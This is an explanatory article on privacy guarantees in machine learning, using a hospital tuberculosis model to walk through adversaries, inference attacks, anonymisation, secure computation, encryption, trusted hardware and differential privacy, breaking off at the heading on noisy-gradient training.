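# Data-Oriented and Model-Oriented Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning

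## What the two promises are and whom they guard against

Privacy-preserving machine learning is a family of methods for building and using predictive models on personal data while limiting what anyone can learn about the people concerned. The methods come from cryptography, statistics and hardware design, and they provide two kinds of guarantee against an adversary, meaning anyone who tries to learn what the guarantee protects. A data-oriented guarantee prevents the adversary from reading private facts in the records that go into a system or tying those facts to a person. A model-oriented guarantee limits how much the adversary can learn about the same records from the finished model or its answers.

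The second promise is needed even though a finished model holds no table of patients or customers. The numbers that make up the model are computed from such records during training, so under some conditions an outsider can work backwards from the model to the records.

### From records to a working model

Suppose three hospitals want a model to diagnose tuberculosis in people living with HIV. None has enough such patients alone, so they combine their cases. They own no large computers, so they rent them from a cloud company. Once the model works, they offer it online to doctors elsewhere, who type in a patient's details and receive a probability of tuberculosis and a short written assessment. Every patient in the training data has HIV, and each record contains the patient's age, postcode, blood counts, history of drug use, doctor's notes and eventual diagnosis.

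A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. In the simplest kind, a linear model, a record becomes a list of numbers x, and the prediction is

f(x) = w · x + b

The computer multiplies each number in x by its own weight in w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A neural network chains together many such sums, with simple non-linear steps in between.

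Training is the search for good weights. The computer starts from arbitrary values, makes a prediction for one record and compares it with the true diagnosis y. A loss function L expresses the error as a single number. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces the error:

w ← w − η∇L

The learning rate η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, takes many such steps, each on one record or a small batch of records.

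After training, the weights stay fixed. Applying the model to a new case is called inference, and it needs only the formula for f(x). Xu, Baracaldo and Joshi (2021) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that inference repeats one part of the training computation and leaves out the gradient and the update. A method that protects the whole training computation can therefore usually protect inference too. However, many cryptographic methods that work for inference are too slow for training.

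A gradient can reveal the record it was computed from. Suppose the hospitals use a linear model with the squared error L = (f(x) − y)² and compute a gradient from one patient's record. The slope for the weights is 2(f(x) − y)x, and the slope for the constant b is 2(f(x) − y). Unless the prediction was exactly right, anyone who has both slopes can divide the first by the second to recover x, the patient's whole list of numbers. Larger models and larger batches make the algebra harder, but the risk applies to them too. In *federated learning*, data holders keep their data and send model updates instead. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey, warns that someone who knows the previous model and one user's update may be able to infer a training example.

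Xu and colleagues divide the data's route from the clinic to the outside doctor into four stages: data preparation, training and evaluation, deployment, and serving, when users obtain their predictions. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) also use the example of a hospital that hands its training to a cloud provider in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of ways to use less personal data in machine learning. They mark six points where someone could gain access: the raw training records, the cleaned training records, the queries that users send, the cleaned queries, any copy that the hospital stores, and the trained model. Access at the first five exposes data directly, while the model leaks information indirectly through its weights.

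### Four adversaries

Whether a promise is worth anything to the patients depends on who is looking. In the hospital example four positions matter most.

| Adversary | What they can see if nobody takes precautions | Promise that addresses them |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud operator | Training records, gradients, weights, outside doctors' queries and the answers | Data-oriented |
| Another hospital in the group | The finished model and, in federated learning, each version of the model it receives along the way | Data-oriented for records and updates, model-oriented for the model |
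| An outside doctor who queries the model | The answers to that doctor's own queries, perhaps with probabilities | Model-oriented |
| Someone who obtains the weights | The whole inside of the model, with no limit on use | Model-oriented |

The provider can see the most. In *From Models to Services*, a review of security research on models that companies offer as online services, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a provider with a full view of prompts, outputs and how the service runs, except for what stays on the customer's own machines. They observe that most research centred on the model avoids this issue by trusting the provider. They also list an adversary among the other tenants of a rented cloud, who sees no content but guesses at other customers' prompts from the timing of responses.

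Another hospital is a less obvious threat because it is a partner, but it can subtract its own contribution from any joint total it sees. Two of the three hospitals acting together could isolate the third's contribution. The risk also depends on what a partner or an operator is willing to do. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes an honest-but-curious party, who follows the agreed procedure and reads whatever arrives, from a malicious one, who may also tamper with the training. Protection against an honest-but-curious party can fail against a malicious one.

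The outside doctor and the holder of the weights match a standard distinction in the research. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) calls a threat "black-box" when attackers can only apply the model to inputs of their choice, possibly a limited number of times, and "white-box" when they can inspect its internals. The white-box attacker is stronger, because anyone with the internals can also run the model. This attacker is also realistic, since every recipient has the weights if the hospitals publish the model or put it on doctors' own computers. There are intermediate cases too. For example, an outside doctor may know which public model the hospitals started from and can compare its answers with those of the hospitals' model.

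The doctor's queries also raise a privacy problem, because each one contains the details of a patient who never agreed to help train anything, and the cloud operator can read them unless something prevents it. Abadi and colleagues treat this problem separately from the protection of training data. They note that a model can memorise its training data, but that this risk does not arise at inference. Users may also feel differently about the two uses, since a person who submits data for a diagnosis benefits immediately and may still object to its use in training.

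A defence against one of these people may not protect against another. Staab and colleagues note that a defence built for the trained model, the last point on the route, assumes that every earlier party acts in good faith. If the hospitals upload readable records and then train with enough random noise to hide each patient's influence on the weights, they have a defence against the outside doctor but not against the operator, who has already read the records.

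### The wording of the guarantees

Xu and colleagues formally defined both promises. Under their data-oriented guarantee, which they call input privacy, an adversary "cannot learn private information directly from input training/inference data samples" and cannot connect private information with a particular person's identity. This covers two different situations. In one, the hospitals have encrypted the data, so the adversary never sees it in readable form. In the other, the adversary has a readable table from which the hospitals have removed names and blurred ages and postcodes, and the promise is that nobody can match its rows to patients. The guarantee covers queries as well as training records, so it includes the details that the outside doctor types in. The word "directly" excludes information that leaks through the model.

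The model-oriented guarantee requires that an adversary "cannot derive any private information from a given model" by querying it some number of times. Xu and colleagues call this model privacy for short. Output privacy is a less ambiguous synonym, which *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) explains with the example of a letter. The envelope provides input privacy by stopping the postal service from reading the contents. Output privacy means that the person who opens the letter cannot deduce anything the writer meant to leave out. The cloud operator corresponds to the postal service, and the outside doctor to the recipient. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* makes a similar distinction between *how* a group computes a result and *what* the result discloses.

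No useful model can satisfy the model-oriented definition if it is read literally. Suppose the hospitals' data show that a certain pattern of blood counts in people with HIV nearly always means tuberculosis. A doctor who queries the model with a new patient's blood counts then derives private information about that patient, who may never have visited any of the three hospitals. The model is meant to provide this information. De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, treats such disclosure as unavoidable and recommends focusing more narrowly on what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anybody else.

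Practical methods reduce that excess without removing it. The best known is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's or one record's data can change the probabilities of a computation's outputs. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes it as a bound on what an attacker can learn about each record. This bound still permits some leakage, so a model trained with differential privacy would fail the 2021 definition as written.

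The same definition is too lax in another respect, because it covers only querying and not an adversary who has the weights. Xu and colleagues do discuss white-box attackers elsewhere in their survey. Of the two remedies they list, adding noise during training also protects weights that the hospitals publish, but restricting how often and in what pattern people may query the model gives no protection once the weights are out. A usable definition drops the word "any" and adds the weights: a model-oriented guarantee limits what an adversary can learn about the training data from the trained model or its answers.

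Researchers disagree about whether the first promise, input privacy, is enough on its own to be called privacy. Trask and colleagues list federated learning among the techniques that can provide input privacy, as does *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), which defines input privacy as the ability to "process information without gaining interpretable access to it". In *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust*, Usynin, Ziller and colleagues (2021) call keeping data out of other people's sight secrecy, and reserve "privacy" for control over how much anyone can learn about an individual. They object to calling federated learning "privacy-preserving" when it lacks formal guarantees, and equally to using the label for systems that offer only encryption. Their usage is safer for the hospitals' patients, who would hardly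 expect a "privacy-preserving" service to leave the outside doctor free to extract their notes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work connecting cryptography and AI, notes that when training is confidential, only the trained model discloses information about the data, and it is still open to attack.

### What an adversary may try to learn

Attacks on a trained model differ in what the attacker wants to know. *Membership inference* is finding out whether a given record was in the training data. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of how researchers define such attacks, set it out as a game between the adversary and a challenger, who stands in for the hospitals:

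1. The challenger draws a training set of n records at random from some population and flips a coin.
2. On heads the challenger picks one record from the training set; on tails, a fresh record from the population.
3. The challenger trains the model on the training set.
4. The adversary receives the record and the model, knows the population and the training method, and guesses how the coin fell.

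Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the usual score is the adversary's advantage, 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a correct guess. An adversary who is right 60 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.2, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. Salem and colleagues warn that an attack with about 50 per cent accuracy over a whole population may do much better against particular people, so it also makes sense to measure how many members an attack identifies while wrongly naming very few non-members. In the hospital example, a correct guess that a neighbour's record was in the training data reveals that the neighbour has HIV.

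In *attribute inference*, an attacker uses the model and partial knowledge of a person to work out a hidden feature of that person. An employer who knows an employee's age, postcode and blood counts might use the hospitals' model to infer whether the employee has a history of drug use. Some attributes are easy to guess without the model, so scoring needs more care than in the membership game. Salem and colleagues measure the advantage as (p − G)/(1 − G), where p is the attacker's success rate and G is the success rate of someone with the same prior knowledge but no model. If nine patients in ten have no history of drug use, always guessing "none" is right 90 per cent of the time, so an attacker who is right 95 per cent of the time has an advantage of one half.

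*Property inference* reveals facts about the training set as a whole and need not expose any single patient. An outsider might work out what share of the hospitals' patients carry drug-resistant tuberculosis. The hospitals had agreed to keep this figure confidential, and it could stigmatize the district they serve.

*Training-data extraction* means making a model output text or other data it was trained on. Here an outside doctor might phrase a query so that the written assessment repeats a sentence from a real patient's notes, including the patient's name. NIST describes membership inference as a building block for extraction because an attacker can have a model produce many candidate passages and then test which of them were in the training data. Model inversion is a weaker, related attack that reconstructs a typical member of a class, such as an average-looking tuberculosis case. The result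 resembles the training data but doesn't reproduce any one record.

### Two meanings of "model privacy"

Training-data extraction is easily confused with *model extraction*, in which an attacker queries a service to copy the model itself. The term "model privacy" is also ambiguous. Some writers use it for keeping the weights secret, and others, including Xu and colleagues, for keeping the training data from leaking through the model. De Cristofaro separates the two by who would be harmed. A trading firm's model is intellectual property, so its parameters should stay private, while in medicine the priority is protecting the people in the training data. Zhou and colleagues also count model weights, users' data and training data as separate assets. They note that studies of model theft treat the provider as the victim, whereas work on encrypted inference treats it as a potential attacker.

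Securing one kind of privacy does not secure the other. The hospitals could keep their weights secret and still run a service whose answers repeat patients' notes, or they could publish weights that reveal very little about any patient. NIST states that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. Some proponents of designs that hide a model by shuffling its internal values made a related mistake when they offered differential privacy for the users' inputs as evidence that the model was safe. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) shows why this argument fails. Differential privacy for inputs compares what one fixed model returns for two neighbouring inputs, whereas secrecy of the model depends on whether an attacker can tell two models apart on the same input. Under such a design, an attacker who can choose the queries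 can tell certain pairs of models apart with certainty, however private the inputs are.

The two meanings are connected through model theft. Salem and colleagues leave model theft out of their survey because it does not directly reveal training data, but they add that a successful theft turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one. An outside doctor who copied the hospitals' model could then attack the copy at home, with no limit on queries. The patients have no other interest in keeping the weights secret, and "model-oriented guarantee" refers here only to the protection of their data.

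## Proofs about data: anonymisation, encryption and local noise

The three hospitals can keep the data-oriented promise by blurring their records before sharing them, letting the cloud operator compute on data it cannot read, or having each patient add random errors to their data before submitting it. Mathematical proofs support all of these methods except those that rely on special hardware. Each proof holds only under assumptions, which may be about what the adversary already knows, how much computing power they have or how many parties conspire.

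### Anonymised tables

Removing names from a table does little to protect the people in it. In *k-anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) describes how an agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 employees and relatives, without their names. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of the city of Cambridge, which contained names, birth dates, sexes and postcodes. Six people on the list had Governor William Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one in his postcode, so anyone with both files could find his medical records by matching birth date, sex and postcode.

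Birth date, sex and postcode are quasi-identifiers, attributes that do not identify anyone on their own but can in combination. A table is *k-anonymous* if every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 others. Data holders usually achieve this by deleting values or generalising them, for example replacing the age 34 with the band 30–39. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) states that, in a k-anonymous table, someone who knows only a person's quasi-identifiers cannot pick out that person's row with confidence greater than 1/k.

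Suppose one of the hospitals prepares this table for the cloud operator:

| Row | Age | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39 | 130** | Tuberculosis |
| 2 | 30–39 | 130** | Tuberculosis |
| 3 | 30–39 | 130** | Tuberculosis |
| 4 | 30–39 | 130** | Tuberculosis |
| 5 | 40–49 | 148** | Tuberculosis |
| 6 | 40–49 | 148** | Pneumonia |
| 7 | 40–49 | 148** | No infection |
| 8 | 40–49 | 148** | No infection |

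The table is 4-anonymous. An employee of the cloud company may know that a neighbour, aged 34 and living in postcode 13053, is one of the hospital's patients. The employee cannot tell which of rows 1 to 4 belongs to the neighbour, but all four contain the same diagnosis, so the employee still learns it. The 1/k bound limits only the probability of matching a person to a row, so it falls short of the data-oriented guarantee as Xu and colleagues define it.

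In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack and estimate how often it would be possible by chance. With 60,000 records, three equally common diagnoses and groups of five, the other four members of a group all match the first with probability (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would then have a single diagnosis, exposing about 740 people. An attacker can also use background knowledge to rule out diagnoses. If a group contains only heart disease and viral infections, and the attacker knows that the target is very unlikely to have heart disease, the attacker can infer that the target has a viral infection.

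Their remedy, *ℓ-diversity*, requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. An attacker must then rule out ℓ − 1 values to be sure of the remaining one. One way to make "well-represented" precise uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. If p(s) is the share of a group's records with value s, the rule is

−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ

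The three diagnoses in rows 5 to 8 have shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their entropy is log 2.8, so the group is only 2.8-diverse. Rows 1 to 4 have zero entropy and are 1-diverse, which gives no protection.

A diverse group can still reveal sensitive information about its members. Li and colleagues imagine a table of 10,000 virus tests, of which 1 per cent are positive. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as a two-valued attribute allows, yet everyone in it appears to have a 50 per cent chance of infection instead of 1 per cent. A group with 49 positives and one negative has the same diversity as a group with one positive and 49 negatives. Li and colleagues also point out that distinct values may be close in meaning. A group containing gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer is 3-diverse, but every member has a stomach complaint.

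They therefore proposed *t-closeness*, which requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in each group to lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. They measure the distance as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose any two different diagnoses are one unit apart. Tuberculosis is the diagnosis in 5/8 of the hospital's table and in all of rows 1 to 4, so 3/8 of the distribution has to move. The table therefore satisfies t-closeness only if t is at least 0.375.

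This definition treats the distribution in the whole table as public, and Li and colleagues justify this by arguing that any useful release reveals it. Their argument works poorly for the hospitals, whose training data contain only people with HIV. If the table had a column for HIV status, every group would match the whole table perfectly. *(ℓ,δ)-Diversity* (2025) makes the general point that a table in which everyone has the same sensitive value satisfies t-closeness with t = 0 and reveals that value for everyone.

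All of these rules also depend on the choice of quasi-identifiers. Sweeney explicitly assumed that the data holder can recognise which attributes also appear in outside sources, but conceded that the holder cannot always know what each recipient knows. For instance, the hospital might leave blood counts exact, and an employer with the results of a staff health check could then match on them. Sweeney suggested policies and contracts as a supplement.

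The cautious response is to treat every column as a quasi-identifier. Cohen (2022) showed in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* that even this can fail. Suppose an algorithm hides no more than it must to reach 2-anonymity, and it has replaced a yes/no answer with a star in both records of a group of two. It would not have hidden the answers if they were the same, so a reader can infer that one is "yes" and the other "no". Cohen proved that attackers can undo part of the generalisation whenever an algorithm uses a fixed hierarchy, such as city, region and country, and generalises no record more than necessary.

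Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, reply that hardly anyone uses such minimal generalisation, because it is hard to compute. Practical programs blur more than they need to, delete values or average them, and the paper treats these steps as irreversible. It also proposes *probabilistic k-anonymity*, whose definition states the intended protection directly. An intruder who knows the released data, the method and any outside list of named people must have at most a 1/k chance of linking a person to the right record. This rules out any method that attackers can reverse beyond that limit, but the hospitals would still have to prove that their method meets the definition.

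*Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data* (Chhillar, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the reply is too optimistic about practical programs. It examines ARX, a widely used open-source tool for anonymising health data, in a mode that can blur each group to a different degree. The program repeatedly picks out the group that preserves the most detail. A record in a later group therefore did not fit an earlier one, which rules out some of its possible original values. Without any outside information, the number of possible original records fell by average factors of between 7 and 39,000 in some groups. Narrowing the possibilities does not name a patient, but it means the group hides its members less well than its blurred ranges suggest. The developers of ARX added a warning to its documentation in August 2025.

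### Secure multi-party computation

Anonymisation leaves a table that people can read. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) avoids this by letting several parties compute a result from their joint data while seeing only that result. *Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) explains the standard definition by comparison with an ideal world, where an incorruptible outsider collects everyone's inputs, computes the result and gives each party its output. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm against it than in the ideal world. The hospitals can therefore judge whether the guarantee suits them without understanding the cryptography, by asking whether they would be content for a perfectly honest outsider to train the model and give it back.

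Additive secret sharing is one of the simplest building blocks. Suppose a hospital wants to contribute the number 37 without revealing it. It works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum, and proceeds as follows:

1. It draws two random numbers between 0 and 99, say 58 and 91.
2. It chooses the third so that the total is right: 37 − 58 − 91 = −112, which is 88 modulo 100.
3. It sends one of the three numbers, called shares, to each of three separate servers.

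The shares add up to 237, which is 37 modulo 100. Two servers that pool 58 and 91 learn nothing about the secret, because each possible secret from 0 to 99 corresponds to exactly one value of the third share, and all those values are equally likely. This holds however much computing power the servers have, provided the shares are truly random and at least one server does not pool its share with the other two.

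Servers can add secrets without seeing them. Suppose a second hospital splits 25 into 10, 40 and 75. Each server adds the two shares it holds modulo 100, and the three servers get 68, 31 and 63. These totals sum to 162, or 62 modulo 100, which is the sum of the two hospitals' secrets, 37 and 25.

Multiplication requires the servers to communicate. Before the real data arrive, they prepare shares of two random numbers a and b, which none of them knows, and of their product c = ab. To multiply secrets x and y, they reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b. These differences look random because a and b are random. Since

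xy = c + db + ea + de

each server can compute its share of the product from shares it already has. Any calculation built from additions and multiplications can proceed in this way, including the training of a neural network once its non-linear steps have suitable approximations.

The strength of the proof depends on whether the parties are honest-but-curious (also called *semi-honest*) or *malicious*. In the example, a malicious third server could report 73 instead of 63, and the total would come out as 72 without anyone noticing. Protocols that withstand malicious parties add checks that catch such changes. In some settings, a deviation could also expose someone's input, so security against semi-honest parties is not enough. Lindell describes a middle level for *covert* parties, who may cheat but are caught with a set probability. This suits settings in which a party caught cheating would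 face a real penalty.

Even full protection against malicious parties does not stop a party from lying about its data. In Lindell's example, two people want to know which of them earns more, and one can enter the highest possible salary. A hospital could likewise submit records of invented patients. One remedy is for a trusted body to sign the inputs and for the computation to verify the signatures, which adds some overhead.

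Some systems for joint training also fail to meet the "nothing beyond the output" standard. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Machine Learning over Relational Data*, consider an insurance company and a hospital that hold different facts about overlapping groups of people. The weakest designs hide the raw data but reveal the gradients, from which a party may easily derive the data. Better designs hide the gradients but show both parties which people appear in both databases. If the joint training concerns patients with a particular disease, the insurer then learns which of its customers have it. The number of matches may also be confidential. Only a design that hides the gradients, the matches and their number satisfies the MPC definition.

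### Secure aggregation

Federated learning needs much less from cryptography, because the server only has to add up the hospitals' updates. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual update. *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) describes a common version in which each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, or mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

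Suppose the hospitals' updates are 12, 30 and 5, again modulo 100. Hospitals A and B agree on the mask 47, A and C on 81, and B and C on 66.

| Hospital | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 + 47 + 81 | 40 |
| B | 30 − 47 + 66 | 49 |
| C | 5 − 81 − 66 | 58 |

The server adds 40, 49 and 58 and gets 147, or 47 modulo 100. This is the true total of 12 + 30 + 5, because the masks cancel. Each received number on its own could correspond to any update.

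The hospitals can agree on their masks over an open network by a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two parties derive a shared secret from messages that eavesdroppers may read. The masks then stay secret only under a computational assumption, namely that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a realistic time. If hospital C loses its connection after A and B have sent their numbers, the masks no longer cancel, so practical protocols need a way to recover the missing masks. If the server conspires with B and C, it learns both of A's masks and can read A's update.

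The server also sees the total in every round, and Capano and colleagues count these intermediate updates as leakage that training entirely on encrypted data avoids. The proof covers a single hospital's update within a round, but not the sequence of totals.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows computing on data without decrypting it, so a single server can do the work. A small example shows how this is possible. Choose a secret odd number, say p = 101. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, pick random whole numbers r and q, with r small, and compute

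c = m + 2r + pq

The key holder decrypts c by dividing it by p and checking whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). With r = 3 and q = 7, a 1 becomes 714; with r = 2 and q = 5, another 1 becomes 510. The product of the two encrypted numbers, 364,140, leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by p = 101, so it decrypts to 1, which is 1 × 1. Their sum, 1,224, leaves a remainder of 12, so it decrypts to 0, which is 1 + 1 modulo 2. A server could compute both the product and the sum of the encrypted numbers without knowing p.

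The terms 2r hide the message, but they also limit how much computation is possible. Multiplication turned remainders of 7 and 5 into a remainder of 35. Once a remainder exceeds 101, decryption becomes unreliable, so full schemes must control this growing noise, for instance by refreshing the encrypted values. Numbers as small as these provide no security. With very large numbers, secrecy depends on the difficulty of finding p from many numbers that are almost multiples of it. Cryptographers have tried and failed to find a fast way to do this, but nobody has proved that it is impossible.

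Capano and colleagues distinguish *additive* schemes, which support only sums, from *fully* homomorphic schemes, which support sums and products and can thus evaluate arbitrary functions. Many schemes work with whole numbers, whereas models use fractions. Xu and colleagues note that the hospitals would have to convert their data to whole numbers and back, which would have some effect on accuracy, although one scheme, CKKS, supports approximate arithmetic directly.

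If all three hospitals hold the same decryption key, any hospital that obtained a copy of another's upload could decrypt it. *Threshold* encryption splits the key so that a set number of hospitals must cooperate to decrypt anything. Encryption also does not ensure a correct answer. Lindell notes that under some encryption schemes, anyone can turn an encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without learning the original amount. A dishonest cloud operator might similarly alter the hospitals' results unless the protocol includes a check.

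### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is isolated hardware designed to run code on data without letting the machine's operator read them. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, keeps its contents encrypted outside the chip and blocks access by other software, including the operating system. The data are readable inside the protected area, so ordinary programs can run on them.

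The hospitals cannot see the rented machine, so they need evidence that it is running the right program in a genuine TEE. *Remote attestation* provides it:

1. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the code loaded into the protected area.
2. It signs the fingerprint, along with a fresh public key created inside the area, using a signing key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The hospital verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expected.
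4. If both are right, the hospital encrypts its records with the fresh public key, and only the code in the protected area can decrypt them.

The signature and the encryption rest on mathematical assumptions, but the main promise does not. No proof rules out a flaw in the chip that an operator with physical access could find. The hospitals have to trust that the manufacturer designed the isolation well, guarded its signing keys and did not build in a backdoor. They must also trust that attackers cannot deduce the data from timing or memory access patterns. Attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is free of mistakes, so it will still succeed if the approved program writes patients' records to an unprotected file.

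### Noise added by each person

The methods so far protect exact data. Alternatively, each patient can hand over data that may be wrong. This technique, which researchers now call *randomised response*, goes back to a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for embarrassing questions.

Suppose the hospitals want to know how many patients have a history of drug use. Each patient secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, the patient answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the patient flips again and says "yes" on heads and "no" on tails, whatever the truth is. A patient who has used drugs says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a patient who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4, so every answer is true with probability 3/4.

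The ratio of the two probabilities is 3. This is the number that *differential privacy* limits, and in the local version, where people add noise before sharing their data, the rule is

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) ∈ S]

for any two values x and x′ that a person's data might take and any set S of possible answers, where A is the randomising procedure. Here e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means more protection.

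By Bayes' rule, a "yes" multiplies an observer's odds that the patient has used drugs by exactly 3. An observer who put the chance at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) should now put it at 25 per cent (odds of 3 to 9). The factor is the same whatever the observer knew beforehand and however much computing power they have. The guarantee requires only that the patient really flips the coins and keeps the results secret.

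The hospitals can still estimate the overall rate. If a share p of patients has used drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is

q = (3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

and therefore p = 2q − 1/2. If 300 of 1,000 patients say "yes", the estimate is 10 per cent, or 100 patients. The random answers give this count a typical error of about 29. With a million patients and the same rates, the typical error would be about 900. If a trusted party collected the true answers and added noise only to the total, which is the *central* form of differential privacy, the error at the same ε would be between one and two patients in both cases. Capano and colleagues give the general rule: the error grows with the square root of the number of people under local noise and stays constant under central noise. They cite a telemetry system at Google, based on local noise, that failed to detect a signal common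 to a million users despite billions of reports.

Privacy losses add up across a whole record. If a patient answers 20 such questions, the guarantee weakens to ε = 20 ln 3, which allows a ratio of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. To keep the overall ε at ln 3, the patient would have to answer each question almost at random. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez make this point about releasing individual records with differential privacy. Such a release amounts to asking for the value of each record, so the noise has to be large enough to hide a complete change in that value. They prefer k-anonymity here because its 1/k bound is meaningful for any k, whereas a differential privacy bound with a very large ε rules out almost nothing. Their preference depends, however, on the hospital being right about the quasi-identifiers, an assumption that randomised response does not need.

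### Why queries need a different protection

Noise is tolerable in training because errors in thousands of records partly cancel, but the outside doctor's query concerns one patient, so no other errors offset the noise in it. Xu and colleagues conclude that anonymisation and noise are generally incompatible with inference, since the user wants an accurate prediction for one particular person.

Local differential privacy limits how accurate the service's predictions can be. Suppose the doctor randomises a patient's whole record with ε = ln 3 before sending it. Any prediction the service computes from the noisy record obeys the same bound, so it can flag a person with tuberculosis at most three times as often as a person without it. If it catches 75 per cent of the people with tuberculosis, it must raise a false alarm for at least 25 per cent of the others, however good its model is. To be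 right 99 per cent of the time for both groups, the service would have to flag people with tuberculosis at least 99 times as often as the others, which requires an ε of at least about 4.6. With that little noise, the operator could draw nearly the conclusions that the noise was meant to prevent.

Systems therefore usually protect queries with encryption or trusted hardware. With HE, the doctor encrypts the patient's details under the doctor's own key and sends them to the service. For a linear model, the operator only has to multiply each encrypted number by a known weight and add the results, which even an additive scheme allows. The doctor decrypts the answer, and the operator never sees the details or the prediction. A neural network's non-linear steps require more complex encrypted computation. With a TEE, the doctor checks the attestation and sends the query to the protected area, which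 returns an encrypted answer.

### What the proofs leave out

Outside knowledge weakens anonymisation most. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals in the same city that each publish an anonymised table, one 4-anonymous and the other 6-anonymous. An employer knows that Alice is 28, lives in postcode 13012 and recently visited both. Four rows in one table could be hers and six in the other, but AIDS is the only condition that appears in both sets, so the employer learns her diagnosis even though each table meets its anonymity standard. Experiments on census data confirmed that tables satisfying k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity or t-closeness are open to this kind of attack, although Ganta and colleagues note that the designers of these rules never intended them for independent releases. Differential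 privacy holds against arbitrary outside knowledge, and its bound weakens by a known amount with each further release.

A proof also describes an idealised procedure, and a program may depart from it. Suppose a hospital reuses the random shares 58 and 91 when it splits its next secret, 40. The third share changes from 88 to 91, so the third server can subtract one from the other and learn that the secrets differ by 3. Under the proof, a single server should learn nothing. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, and Capano and colleagues warn that this can make the sampling of noise fail inside cryptographic protocols. Lindell notes that a protocol proved secure on its own may not remain secure while other protocols run at the same time. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) includes recurring errors in such applications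 in its survey.

Encryption and trusted hardware do not limit what a correct result reveals. If two people use MPC to compute the average of their salaries, each can work out the other's from the answer. Luo and colleagues note that a trained model can leak personal information in the same way without violating the definition of MPC.

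## Proofs about models: differentially private training and its limits

A model can leak patient data even if its training was fully encrypted, so the hospitals can add random noise during training. This is the central form of differential privacy (DP), and its guarantee applies to the finished model. The patients hand over accurate data, so they have to trust whoever runs the training, unless a cryptographic protocol replaces that party.

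### The definition

Let D be the hospitals' training set and D′ the same set without one record, say that of a patient called Maria. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one record and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The rule must also hold with D and D′ exchanged. For any kind of model Maria might worry about, the probability that training with her record produces it is at most e^ε times the probability without her record, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1. Suppose S contains every model that repeats a sentence from her notes. If training without her record would almost never produce such a model, training with it must almost never do so either.

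Because S can be any set, the limit covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also holds against very well-informed adversaries. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) allows for an adversary who knows the training procedure, has the weights and controls some or even all of the other records.

They describe δ as the probability that the plain ε guarantee fails. It has to be tiny, because a larger δ permits blatant leaks. A procedure that picks one of N records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. With 10,000 patients, a δ of 1/10,000 would thus allow the hospitals to publish one patient's complete file. Capano and colleagues note that machine learning typically uses a δ far below 1/N.

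Some researchers compare D with a dataset in which another person's record replaces Maria's, instead of one without her record. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of ε for additions and removals ensures only 2ε for replacements. Two published values of ε are comparable only if both use the same convention.

### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

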